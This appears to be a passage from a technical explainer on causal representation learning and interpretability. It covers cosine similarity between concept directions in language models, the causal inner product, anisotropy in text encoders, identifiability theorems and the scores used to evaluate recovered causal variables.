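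In the chain, if three coordinates equal rain, river level and closures exactly and are unaffected by style, the penalty is $0.8^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.4^2 = 1.05$. Replacing the river level with its noise term, $N_L = (L - 0.8R)/0.6$, and closures with $N_C$ reduces the penalty to zero. But then no coordinate equals the river level, and computing it requires combining the coordinates for $R$ and $N_L$.

Even if snowmelt and the other contributors to $N_L$ are genuine, independent causes, the penalty does not single out the coordinates that represent them. It is also zero for any rotation of the three new coordinates, including ones that blend rain, snowmelt and the duty officer's mood. The coordinates also become correlated under intervention. If the engineers' dam holds $L$ at a fixed low level, the coordinate $(L - 0.8R)/0.6$ falls by the same amount for every extra unit of rain, and its correlation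 with rain goes from 0 to −1.

The method classifies pictures well. On PACS, a benchmark with four styles of picture, Lv and colleagues report 86.3% average accuracy on the unseen style with a standard small network, compared with 85.7% for the best earlier method, which alters pictures in the same way, and 79.9% for ordinary training. In the ablations, requiring only that coordinates stay the same when the style changes gave 85.0%, and also requiring zero correlations gave 85.4%, so decorrelation added 0.4 points. The average combines a gain on sketches, from 79.5 to 82.5%, with a loss on paintings, from 86.0 to 84.2%. Uncorrelated coordinates duplicate less of each other's information, which could help a classifier whether or not any of them corresponds to a cause.

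## Cosine similarity between concept directions in language models

Training adjusts a language model's vectors to improve its text predictions. Nobody chooses the angles between them to match a causal graph, so the angles are worth measuring. Researchers look for a direction in the model's activations that stands for a concept, such as French as opposed to English, and compute the cosine between two such directions. They tend to interpret a cosine near 0 as a sign that the model represents the concepts separately, and a large cosine as a sign that it mixes them. Both interpretations can be wrong, for reasons that include one unrelated to language.

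The cosine depends on the coordinate system. The vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular. If we triple the first coordinate, as when converting yards to feet, they become $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and their cosine is

$$\frac{3 \cdot 3 - 1 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.8.$$

The daily measurements of rain and river level avoid this problem, because each coordinate is a day and all days count equally. The coordinates inside a language model have no such natural units. The model turns the text so far, $x$, into a vector $\lambda(x)$. It also has a vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$ (a word or a piece of a word), and it gives the next token the probability

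$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big).$$

If we triple the first coordinate of every token vector $\gamma(y)$ and divide the first coordinate of every text vector $\lambda(x)$ by three, the inner products $\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)$ stay the same, and so do the predictions, but the cosines between token vectors change. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the predictions also stay the same if we replace $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it cannot favour one of these coordinate systems over another, although the starting values and other details of training might.

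### Concepts that can vary freely

Park and colleagues look for an inner product that suits the concepts. They treat a concept as an aspect of the output that can change on its own, and they specify it with counterfactual word pairs, such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen") for male→female.

Two concepts are "causally separable" if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of male or female and English or French. English→French and English→Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be translated into both languages at once.

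Two concepts are separable if their values can be combined freely, even if some combinations are rare. Gender and language would be separable even in a collection where most French texts are about men. Rain and river level would also be separable, even though one causes the other, because a sentence can describe heavy rain and a low river. We therefore cannot infer anything about the causal graph of the world from directions being perpendicular in this sense. "Causal" here refers to a concept's effect on the model's output.

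Each concept $W$ has two directions. In the space of token vectors, which Park and colleagues call the unembedding space, the differences $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$ and $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ should be parallel, and their common direction is $\gamma_W$. It works as a probe, because the formula for the probabilities gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

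In the space of text vectors, the embedding space, the direction $\lambda_W$ is the change from a text like "He is the monarch of England" to the same text with "She". Adding it should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" and leave the odds of "roi" over "king" alone. For every concept $Z$ separable from $W$, this requires

$$\lambda_W \cdot \gamma_W > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_W \cdot \gamma_Z = 0.$$

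Each of these inner products pairs a vector from one space with a vector from the other, so a change of coordinates does not affect the result. It can change the cosine between $\gamma_W$ and $\gamma_Z$, because both vectors come from the same space.

A "causal inner product" is one that makes the directions of separable concepts perpendicular. If we write it as $\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top M v$, then $M\gamma_W$ meets both conditions on $\lambda_W$. $M$ converts a direction that measures a concept into one that changes it, as long as there are enough separable concepts to span the space.

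### The inverse-covariance formula

Finding $M$ directly from concepts would take thousands of them, so Park and colleagues instead make an assumption about the vocabulary. They assume that if $W$ and $Z$ are separable, the scores $\lambda_W \cdot \gamma$ and $\lambda_Z \cdot \gamma$ of a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary are independent, or at least uncorrelated. For example, knowing that a random word is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

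Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the token vectors. The covariance of the two scores is $\lambda_W^\top \Sigma \lambda_Z$, and substituting $M\gamma_W$ and $M\gamma_Z$ turns the assumption into $\gamma_W^\top M \Sigma M \gamma_Z = 0$. The simplest way to make this agree with $\gamma_W^\top M \gamma_Z = 0$ is to choose $M = \Sigma^{-1}$, because then $M\Sigma M = M$. The result is

$$\langle \gamma_W, \gamma_Z \rangle_C = \gamma_W^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \gamma_Z.$$

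This undoes the tripling in the example. If the tokens were equally spread out in both coordinates before the tripling, the first coordinate now has nine times the variance of the second. The formula divides that coordinate's contribution by nine, which gives $9/9 - 1 = 0$ again. Any other invertible transformation of the token vectors cancels in the same way.

The theory allows a family of inner products with one free parameter per dimension, and Park and colleagues write that they have no principle for choosing among them. The angles also depend on the vocabulary, because the formula counts every token once, however rare it is.

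Since $\gamma_W^\top \Sigma^{-1} \gamma_Z$ equals $\lambda_W^\top \Sigma \lambda_Z$, the new cosine is the correlation between two concepts' scores across vocabulary entries, whereas the correlation in the earlier example was across days.

### The experiment with LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a 2023 model. Its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, each with a vector of 4,096 coordinates. Most of the 27 concepts they used came from a standard set of word analogies and covered grammar (verb→past tense), meaning (male→female) and facts (country→capital). They added four pairs of languages and a contrast between common and rare synonyms. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. Both words had to be single tokens, which excluded "princess".

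They averaged the differences between counterfactual pairs within each concept to get its direction. To check that the direction was real, they left out one pair at a time and measured how well its difference lined up with the average of the others. They then compared this with the result for 100,000 random pairs of words. For 26 concepts, the counterfactual pairs lined up much better than the random pairs. The exception was thing→part, with pairs such as ("bus", "seats").

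Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. The larger values formed blocks, one for the ten verb concepts and one for the languages. Part of the similarity within these blocks follows from how the concepts are defined. English→French and French→German both contain French, so if the vectors for the three languages were perpendicular and equally long, the two contrasts would have a cosine of −0.5, whatever else the model had learned. The verb concepts overlap similarly because several start from the same base form. Capitalisation was also linked to every language contrast except French→Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, while German capitalises all nouns.

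Surprisingly, the ordinary cosine did almost as well as the causal inner product on LLaMA-2. Its main flaw was that it gave large values between the contrast of common and rare words and many concepts separable from it, which the causal inner product reduced. On Gemma-2B, a newer model, the ordinary cosine did not reflect the concepts at all, while the causal inner product still did.

### Random directions are nearly perpendicular too

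*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an objection from Golechha and Nandi (2024) that even random concepts can have nearly perpendicular directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Take two random directions in $d$ dimensions and turn the axes so that the first one is $(1, 0, \ldots, 0)$. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages $1/d$, so the cosine has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For large $d$ it follows a bell curve. The mean absolute value of a bell curve is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so

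$$\text{mean } |\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}.$$

| Dimensions | Mean absolute cosine | Range that contains 95% of cosines |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.20 | −0.48 to 0.48 |
| 768 | 0.029 | −0.07 to 0.07 |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

With 27 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest of the 351 pairwise cosines would usually be only about 0.05. We should expect a grid of near-zero values both if the concepts are separable and if the directions are noise.

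The table assumes that directions are equally likely to point anywhere. Real vectors often vary more along some coordinates than others, which makes chance cosines larger. If one coordinate accounts for half of the total variance, the mean absolute cosine between two random vectors is about 0.27 for normally distributed data in thousands of dimensions. Whitening, which multiplies the vectors by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, equalises the variances and brings the mean back down to the value in the table. The causal inner product is the ordinary inner product after whitening, so it can turn large cosines into small ones for any set of directions. Lee and colleagues report that Golechha and coauthors showed this happening to random vectors without any causal separability.

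This weakens some of the evidence from LLaMA-2 and Gemma more than the rest. The near-zero cosines between separable concepts are now weak evidence, and so is their shrinkage after whitening. The test with left-out pairs is unaffected, because it included random word pairs as a comparison. The pattern of exceptions is also still some evidence, since chance would not explain why they involve capitalisation and German.

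### Hierarchies, and how far the theory reaches

Counterfactual pairs do not suit categories such as "mammal", which has no natural opposite. In later work, Park and colleagues extended the theory to hierarchies, again as Lee and colleagues describe. If mammals are a kind of animal, then the step from "animal" to "mammal" should be perpendicular to "animal" itself:

$$(v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}) \cdot v_{\text{animal}} \approx 0.$$

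They found cosines close to zero for such cases. The cosine is not close to zero when a random vector $r$ replaces "animal", but Lee and colleagues consider this contrast nearly trivial. This is because the inner product of the "mammal" vector with $r$ is close to zero, so $(v_{\text{mammal}} - r) \cdot r$ is about $-\lVert r \rVert^2$, which is never zero.

The zero for the true category can also be automatic, depending on how one estimates the vectors. Suppose that 100 animal words have random vectors of length 1, all nearly perpendicular to each other, and that the vector for a category is the average over its words. If 20 of the words are mammals, then $v_{\text{mammal}} \cdot v_{\text{animal}}$ and $\lVert v_{\text{animal}} \rVert^2$ are both about 0.01, so $v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}$ is nearly perpendicular to $v_{\text{animal}}$. Any 20 of the animal words would give the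 same result. A fair test would therefore compare real subcategories with random subsets of the same category.

Lee and colleagues also stress that the theory covers only the last layer. It starts from the formula in which the text vector and the token vectors directly determine the probabilities. A vector from a middle layer passes through further layers before it reaches that formula, so the inverse covariance of the token vectors may not be the right correction there. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear directions, and the strongest effects of changing them, in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. The claim should also specify whether it means that the concept can be read from the vector or that the model uses it.

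Word pairs can also be ambiguous. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) notes that ("king", "queen") could represent the change from male to female, from words starting with k to words starting with q, or from one playing card to the next. Averaging over many pairs helps, because pairs like ("actor", "actress") differ in gender but not in first letter, but it can't remove a difference that all the pairs share. Other concepts, such as truth, have no word pairs, since no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Nguyen and Leng instead subtract the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, which covers more concepts but loses the close control of changing a single word.

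### When unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.9

A high cosine can be as uninformative as a low one, most clearly in text encoders. In *Correlation Is Not Enough*, Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee (2026) tested three encoders trained on biomedical text by comparing pairs of related phrases from one field with pairs of unrelated phrases from different fields, such as a cortisol reading and stock-market volatility.

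| Encoder | Average cosine, related pairs | Average cosine, unrelated pairs | Cortisol and stress hormone | Cortisol and stock market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| PubMedBERT | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| BioM-ELECTRA | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

BioM-ELECTRA placed cortisol closer to the stock market than to "stress hormone". Every encoder gave all unrelated pairs a cosine similarity of at least 0.35, the cutoff Biswas and colleagues set.

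The usual explanation is that the vectors occupy a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Suppose every vector is the sum of a component shared by all texts and a component specific to its own text, and that the specific components of unrelated texts are perpendicular to each other and to the shared component. The cosine of two unrelated texts is then the shared component's fraction of the squared length, which would be 91% for PubMedBERT. Related pairs have a cosine of 0.946, so their specific components would have a cosine of $(0.946 - 0.910)/0.090 = 0.4$. In this simple model, the encoder distinguishes related from unrelated texts, but the shared component makes the difference between their cosines small. The raw rainfall and river lists had the same problem.

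The level varies between encoders, as *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) also notes, so no fixed cutoff works for all of them. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) tests nineteen encoders and finds that replacing cosine with measures based on ranks, or on sums of absolute differences, improved agreement with human judgements on the nine encoders with crowded vectors but made no difference on the other ten.

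Biswas and colleagues retrained PubMedBERT on phrase pairs and then on a biomedical knowledge graph. They counted two concepts as related if an edge connected them and as unrelated if they were more than two edges apart. With the best cosine similarity cutoff, the retrained model classified pairs with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed links and false ones) of 93.0%, compared with 72.7% before any retraining.

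They work for the developer of a system that keeps a graph of the events in a person's life and treats closeness between two events as a reason to look for a causal link. Their results don't support their claim that, for a single person, getting from correlation to causation is largely "a matter of embedding geometry". Some edges in their training data indicate that one concept is a subtype of another, which is not a causal relation. A missing edge may mean only that nobody has studied the connection. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so even perfect scores would not show whether poor sleep raised cortisol or high cortisol disrupted sleep. The experiment does show that retraining can separate linked concepts from unlinked ones, which is useful for proposing hypotheses.

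### Cosine matrices and entangled concepts

Cosines between concept directions can also show which concepts the directions fail to separate. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, did this for image classifiers, and the method applies to any network with concept directions. They separately fitted a direction to each of 40 attributes labelled in photographs of celebrities. The matrix of cosines had two large blocks, one of attributes typical of men in the photographs and one of attributes typical of women. "Beard" and "necktie" had similar directions, as did "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open".

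The network need not be responsible for such overlaps. Suppose it represents beards along a direction $a$ and neckties along a perpendicular direction $b$ of the same length, and that the two labels have a correlation of $r$ in the photographs. Erogullari and colleagues fit each direction by predicting the activations from one label at a time. The estimate for beards is then $a + rb$, since bearded men often wear ties, and the estimate for neckties is $b + ra$. Their cosine is

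$$\frac{2r}{1 + r^2},$$

which is 0.8 for a correlation of 0.5, although the network's own directions are perpendicular. Fitting both labels together would give $a$ and $b$. Counterfactual pairs avoid the problem too, because only one concept changes within each pair.

Erogullari and colleagues score a concept's orthogonality as 1 minus its average absolute cosine with the other concepts. To raise the score, they add a penalty to the fitting objective:

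$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \alpha\, \lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2,$$

where the rows of $C$ are the concept directions and $CC^\top$ holds their cosines. The penalty resembles that of Lv and colleagues, but it leaves the network as it is and only adjusts the directions.

Within 300 rounds of fitting, the directions became almost perfectly perpendicular, and on average they separated pictures with and without each attribute nearly as well as before. Separation improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". When $\alpha$ was very large, the separation collapsed, because random perpendicular directions satisfy the penalty just as well. The orthogonality score therefore means little without a measure of whether the directions still match their concepts. The new directions also gave cleaner edits in an image generator, where adding "necktie" no longer added a moustache.

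In the example with beards and neckties, pulling the two estimates apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular recovers $a$ and $b$ exactly, but only because the true directions were perpendicular. Smiling raises the cheeks and often opens the mouth, so a network may well represent these attributes along overlapping directions. The penalty would then push the estimates away from the directions the network uses.

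*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives an argument for expecting perpendicular directions in some networks. It considers an encoder whose output feeds linear classifiers, one per concept. Classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts, such as red squares and blue circles, must classify all the others correctly, and must give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. For yes-or-no concepts and standard training, the paper proves that each output vector must be a sum of one part per concept, and that changing different concepts must move the vector in perpendicular directions. The requirement is strict, and real encoders met it only partly. Across several families of image encoders, the average cosine between the directions for different concepts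 was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network, which suggests that training made the directions more perpendicular. The untrained figure is also far above what the formula for random directions gives, so the formula alone would have been a poor baseline.

### Languages as a test of separability

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the causal inner product to four Germanic and four Romance languages. Each pair of languages gives one contrast, for a total of 28. The paper uses translations as counterfactual pairs and tests three newer models: Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

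Most contrasts had a stable direction, though it was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish. Directions for contrasts with no language in common were mostly near-perpendicular. Marinov and colleagues concede that whitening alone can produce this, so they base their argument on the exceptions, which followed known relationships between languages. Directions for contrasts involving German again overlapped with capitalisation. The Italian→Portuguese direction also partly separated French text from Spanish text.

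They also report that the four languages of a family form a tetrahedron (a "simplex" with four points) roughly perpendicular to the direction for the whole family. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and random points in many dimensions form a nearly regular one. The distances between the languages are more informative than the shape, because more similar languages were closer together.

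Translations are imperfect counterfactuals, since two words for the same thing can differ in spelling, frequency and secondary meanings. The overlap between the Italian→Portuguese and French→Spanish directions might come from shared spelling rather than language identity. Adding a language's direction shifted the odds of individual words as expected but gave little control over the language of longer outputs.

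### What a high or low cosine supports

Moving an activation by a distance $t$ along one unit direction changes its projection onto another by $t$ times the cosine between them. A linear probe along one direction will therefore respond to changes along the other when their cosine is high. Like any correlation, a high cosine does not show why the directions overlap. The reason may be trivial, such as a shared word or the choice of examples used to fit the directions.

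A low cosine between two concept directions means probes along them barely interfere with each other. The concepts can still depend on each other in the world, as rain and river level do. A low cosine can also mean that one direction is mostly noise, since a noisy direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any other direction. The estimated direction for thing→part in LLaMA-2 could look separable for that reason alone.

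Each of these alternatives calls for its own comparison:

| Comparison | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Differences between random words, under the same inner product | High dimension or whitening makes everything perpendicular |
| Unrelated texts in the same encoder | All vectors have a large component in common |
| An untrained network with the same design | The architecture produces the angles |
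| Word pairs or examples left out of the estimate | The direction is noise |
| Examples in which the two concepts are uncorrelated | The dataset produces the overlap |
| Contrasts with no word or language in common | The definitions produce the overlap |

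## Recovering the causal variables, and the scores used to show it

A concept direction can be stable and perpendicular to its neighbours even if no coordinate of the network corresponds to a single causal variable. For the street camera, we want to know whether some coordinate represents the river level alone or a blend of river level, rain and umbrellas that closely tracks it. Researchers in causal representation learning have proved theorems about when the data determine the causal variables uniquely. They also compare learned coordinates with the true variables in simulations, where the true values are known.

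### Equivalence classes

As in the set-up of Schölkopf and colleagues, an unknown mixing function $g$ turns the causal variables $Z = (Z_1, \ldots, Z_n)$ into an observation $X = g(Z)$. An encoder $f$ computes the learned coordinates $\hat Z = f(X)$, so the composition $h = f \circ g$ maps the causal variables to the learned coordinates.

We can't expect $\hat Z = Z$, because a picture doesn't determine whether to measure the river in metres or feet, or whether to list it before or after the rain. An identifiability theorem therefore allows a set of functions $h$, called an equivalence class. The variables are identifiable up to this class if every encoder that fits the data and meets the theorem's assumptions has an $h$ in the class.

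| Class | What each learned coordinate may be | Example for rain $R$ and river level $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | A multiple of one true variable | $(-3L,\; 2R)$ |
| Elementwise nonlinear | An invertible function of one true variable | $(e^L,\; e^R)$ |
| Affine | A weighted sum of all the variables plus a constant, if the whole map is invertible | $(R + L,\; R - L)$ |
| Block | Any function of the variables in one group, if the group's coordinates together determine those variables | $(R + e^L,\; R - e^L)$, with umbrellas elsewhere |

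Recovery up to rescaling or an elementwise function gives the river level its own coordinate, even if we don't know how many metres a given value stands for. With affine or block recovery, we have to combine several coordinates to get the river level. Block recovery also requires that the coordinates for rain and river level contain no information about the umbrellas beyond what rain and river level imply.

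### Why pictures alone are not enough

Suppose rainfall $Z_1$ and snowmelt $Z_2$ are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Define two new quantities,

$$S = \frac{Z_1 + Z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad D = \frac{Z_2 - Z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

$S$ and $D$ each have variance 1, and their covariance is $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$. Uncorrelated variables with a joint Gaussian distribution are independent, so $S$ and $D$ have the same joint distribution as rainfall and snowmelt. On a scatter plot, the cloud of points is round, so rotating it by 45 degrees, or any other angle, doesn't change its shape.

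One researcher might claim that the causal variables are rainfall and snowmelt, and that $g$ turns them into pictures. Another might claim that they are $S$ and $D$, and that the mixing function computes $(S - D)/\sqrt 2$ and $(S + D)/\sqrt 2$ before applying $g$. Both theories predict the same pictures with the same frequencies, so we can't tell which is right from the pictures, however many we have. Their predictions differ only when someone changes one variable on its own.

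If the mixing function is linear and at most one variable is Gaussian (follows a bell curve), independence determines the variables up to order and scale. With nonlinear mixing it does not, even when neither variable is Gaussian. We can stretch each variable until it is Gaussian, rotate the pair, and then undo the stretching. The new variables are independent and have the original distributions, but each blends both of the old ones. Independent variables are therefore "notoriously unidentifiable" under nonlinear mixing, as *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) puts it.

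We can't even tell from pictures alone whether the variables affect each other. In the chain from rain to river level to closures, we could call the three noise terms the causal variables and make the equations part of the mixing function. This model has no arrows between its variables, and it fits the pictures just as well.

### What an intervention adds

A warm spring raises average snowmelt by 2 units and leaves rainfall unchanged. The averages of $S$ and $D$ both rise by 1.41. If we know that only one variable's mechanism changed, we can rule out $S$ and $D$ as the causal variables. For a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the two averages shift by $2\sin\theta$ and $2\cos\theta$, and one of these is zero only if $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees. Such a rotation only swaps the variables or reverses their signs.

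When variables affect each other, this test is too simple, because more rain also raises the river. But an intervention on the river level changes only one factor in the joint distribution, so the others cancel when we compare the probabilities before and after:

$$\frac{q(R, L, C)}{p(R, L, C)} = \frac{p(R)\, q(L \mid R)\, p(C \mid L)}{p(R)\, p(L \mid R)\, p(C \mid L)} = \frac{q(L \mid R)}{p(L \mid R)}.$$

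We can estimate this ratio without knowing any of the variables. If we train a classifier to distinguish pictures taken before the intervention from pictures taken afterward, it learns the logarithm of the ratio. The mixing function cancels because it is the same in both periods.

Suppose engineers take full control of the river. In one year they set its level at random from a bell curve centred on 1, and in the next from one centred on −1, both with variance 1. The log ratio between the two years is

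$$\tfrac12 (L + 1)^2 - \tfrac12 (L - 1)^2 = 2L.$$

The ideal classifier's output is therefore the river level itself, up to scale. A pair of hard interventions on the same variable isolates it.

A soft intervention is less informative. For example, the engineers could only add 1 to the level that rain and snowmelt produce. Under the earlier equation $L := 0.8R + 0.6N_L$, the log ratio against an ordinary year is then $2.78(L - 0.8R) - 1.39$. This is a function of the noise term $N_L$, and it mixes the river level $L$ with its direct cause $R$.

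Researchers can also use pairs of observations of the same case before and after an intervention. *Weakly Supervised Causal Representation Learning* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) proves that such pairs make the variables identifiable under mild assumptions, even if the learner doesn't know which variable changed. In the rainfall and snowmelt example, each pair would differ in only one of the two, while $S$ and $D$ would both change every time. But such pairs are hard to get, because we would need pictures of the same street at the same moment with two different amounts of rain.

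### Many environments with unknown changes

In practice, nobody may know which variables changed between two datasets, or whether only one did. Learning which interventions share a target is also hard. Ng and colleagues prove that, for interventions on single variables, knowing which ones share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets, apart from the variables' names.

Their main theorem does without this knowledge. The data come from several environments, such as different seasons or laboratories, and the interventions may be soft and affect several variables at once. Ng and colleagues assume the following:

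- The mixing function is smooth, invertible and the same in every environment.
- The causal graph is also the same everywhere, and each variable is a smooth function of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise.
- Every combination of values is possible, and no exact cancellations hide a dependence.
- The mechanisms vary enough. If we collect the derivatives of the log density up to third order in a list, the differences between environments must be linearly independent, with as many of them as the list has entries.

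They conclude that the data determine the whole causal graph and determine each variable up to a function of itself and its "surrounding parents". A surrounding parent is a direct cause of the variable that is also a direct cause of all the variable's children.

Replacing the river level $L$ with $L' = L - 0.8R$ shows why the definition makes sense. Any change in how $L$ depends on rain is also a change in how $L'$ depends on rain, so soft interventions on the river don't distinguish the two. But closures depend on $L = L' + 0.8R$, so using $L'$ requires an arrow from rain to closures, which the true graph lacks. That missing arrow is why rain is not a surrounding parent of the river level, and it rules out the replacement. Closures have no children, so nothing rules out a similar replacement for them. The theorem would therefore give rain and river level a coordinate each, but the coordinate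 for closures could still include some river level.

The third derivatives show the direction of the arrows. Second derivatives are symmetric in any two variables, so they show only which variables are linked. But if a variable $C$ has no children, it appears in the log density only through a term like $-(C - f(L))^2 / 2\sigma^2$. The second derivative with respect to $C$ is then constant, so any third derivative obtained from it is zero. One can therefore find the last variable in the graph, remove it and repeat.

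Even for a chain of three variables, the theorem needs more than a dozen different environments, because the list of derivatives has about a dozen entries. It also excludes the linear chain used here, because a linear Gaussian model's third derivatives are zero in every environment.

Recorded context can sometimes replace a set of distinct environments. Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, use time or known control signals to find the state of a moving system in video. They leave an image-generating model unchanged and train a small network on its internal vectors. Their theorem gives elementwise recovery if, among other things, the context changes the variables' distributions in enough independent ways. They note that training a network to give similar vectors to frames with similar contexts isn't enough by itself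 for elementwise recovery.

### Recovering a block

Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, aim for a weaker form of recovery than earlier work and use weaker interventions. The closest earlier theorems give elementwise recovery with a general mixing function, but they require a pair of sufficiently different hard interventions on every variable, independent samples, and a known number of variables.

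The new theorem keeps only these last two requirements. Its target is the "active block", all the variables that at least one intervention changes. It relies on the gradient of the log ratio, which measures how the log ratio changes with each variable. When an intervention changes the mechanism of the river level, only the gradient's entries for the river level and its direct causes can be nonzero.

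The theorem adds two conditions on the interventions. The direct causes of every variable in the block must also be in the block, so that the gradients have no entries outside it. The gradients from the environments must also span the block at almost every point, which requires at least as many environments as the block has variables. If an encoder loses no information about the pictures, and its estimated gradients use only as many coordinates as the block has variables, those coordinates are an invertible function of the block alone.

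In the town, interventions on the river alone would not meet the first condition, because rain affects the river and nobody has changed the rain. If the data also include a change in the pattern of rainfall, the theorem can separate rain and river level from umbrellas, but not from each other.

Acartürk and colleagues tried both kinds of recovery on a simulated six-joint robot arm seen by two cameras. When the data met the stronger, older conditions, the encoder estimated the joint angles about as well as a supervised system trained on 6,500 labelled poses. The typical error was 7 degrees for the best joint and 27 degrees for the worst. Training the encoder required no labels, but converting its coordinates into angles required another 1,000 samples with known angles.

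They then used continuous video, which violates nearly all the conditions of the block theorem. Of the 32 learned coordinates, those reserved for the block explained 61% of the variance in the joint angles, compared with 23% when training only rewarded reconstructing the input. So the method concentrates the relevant information in the reserved coordinates. The percentage doesn't measure whether those coordinates exclude other information, which the theorem also guarantees.

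### A test with real light

Most tests of such methods use simulations that follow the method's own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead uses a physical apparatus, a closed tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarizers in between. The five causal variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarizers. A computer sets all five, so their true values are known for every picture.

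The physics is simple. The colours affect the pixels almost linearly until the picture is overexposed, and the polarizers dim the light by a factor that depends on $\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$. Reflections around the edge of the picture reveal the angle of each polarizer. An ordinary network trained with labels recovers all five variables, so the pictures contain the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues also ran each method on data from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel to find out how real-world imperfections affect the results.

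Gamella and colleagues chose one method from each of three families. They gave a contrastive method 60,000 pictures, including a set for an intervention on each variable. Its mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a score that is 1 for a perfect match with the true variables, was 0.891 on simulated pictures and 0.285 on real ones. The causal graph it inferred had an average of 7.6 wrong edges on real data, against 2 on simulated data, and varied greatly from run to run. The method assumes a mixing function without noise, but the real lamp flickers and the sensors add errors whose size depends on the polarizers. Gamella and colleagues suggest that this noise makes the interventions too hard to detect.

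A multiview method looks for what several kinds of measurement have in common. It recovered the colours from the pictures and a group of light sensors, even though different colour settings can produce similar sensor readings, which violates an assumption of the method. It failed to recover a polarizer angle from the pictures and an angle sensor, even though the sensor's reading is practically the angle itself. The part that processed the sensor readings recovered the angle, but the part that processed the pictures didn't.

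The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences in which the target of every intervention is given. On real data, its coordinates explained an average of 9% of the variance in the variables they were supposed to match, compared with 12% on simulated data.

Only the contrastive method's failure clearly comes from the difference between the real tunnel and the assumptions. The other two methods did about as badly on the simulator, so their failures could come from the training procedure, the network design or the amount of data. The test also can't show whether the assumed causal models suit real systems, because a computer chose the inputs according to an artificial causal graph. Gamella and colleagues stress that a method could pass this test and still fail on something more complicated. But if a general method fails here, we have little reason to trust it on street pictures.

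### Three scores and what they target

Identifiability theorems assume unlimited data and perfect training. To measure how well a trained encoder has recovered the causal variables, researchers compute a score from samples of $Z$ and $\hat Z$. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 papers and found that 25 relied mainly on the MCC, 9 on $R^2$ and 2 on a score called DCI.

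The MCC matches each true variable with a different learned coordinate, choosing the matching that gives the highest average correlation:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \operatorname{corr}\!\left(Z_i, \hat Z_{\pi(i)}\right) \right|.$$

The score measures recovery up to permutation and rescaling when it uses the ordinary correlation. Using a rank correlation also allows for invertible, continuous nonlinear functions of each variable, because these either preserve or reverse the order of its values.

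The $R^2$ score is the share of a true variable's variance that a predictor can explain from the learned coordinates. If the predictor is linear and uses all the coordinates, the score tests for affine recovery. If it is nonlinear and uses one group of coordinates, the score tests whether that group contains the information in a block. In both cases, a perfect score is compatible with any amount of mixing inside the group. For example, Sandilya and colleagues report near-perfect blockwise $R^2$ values for their video systems, but these values can't confirm the elementwise recovery that their theorem guarantees.

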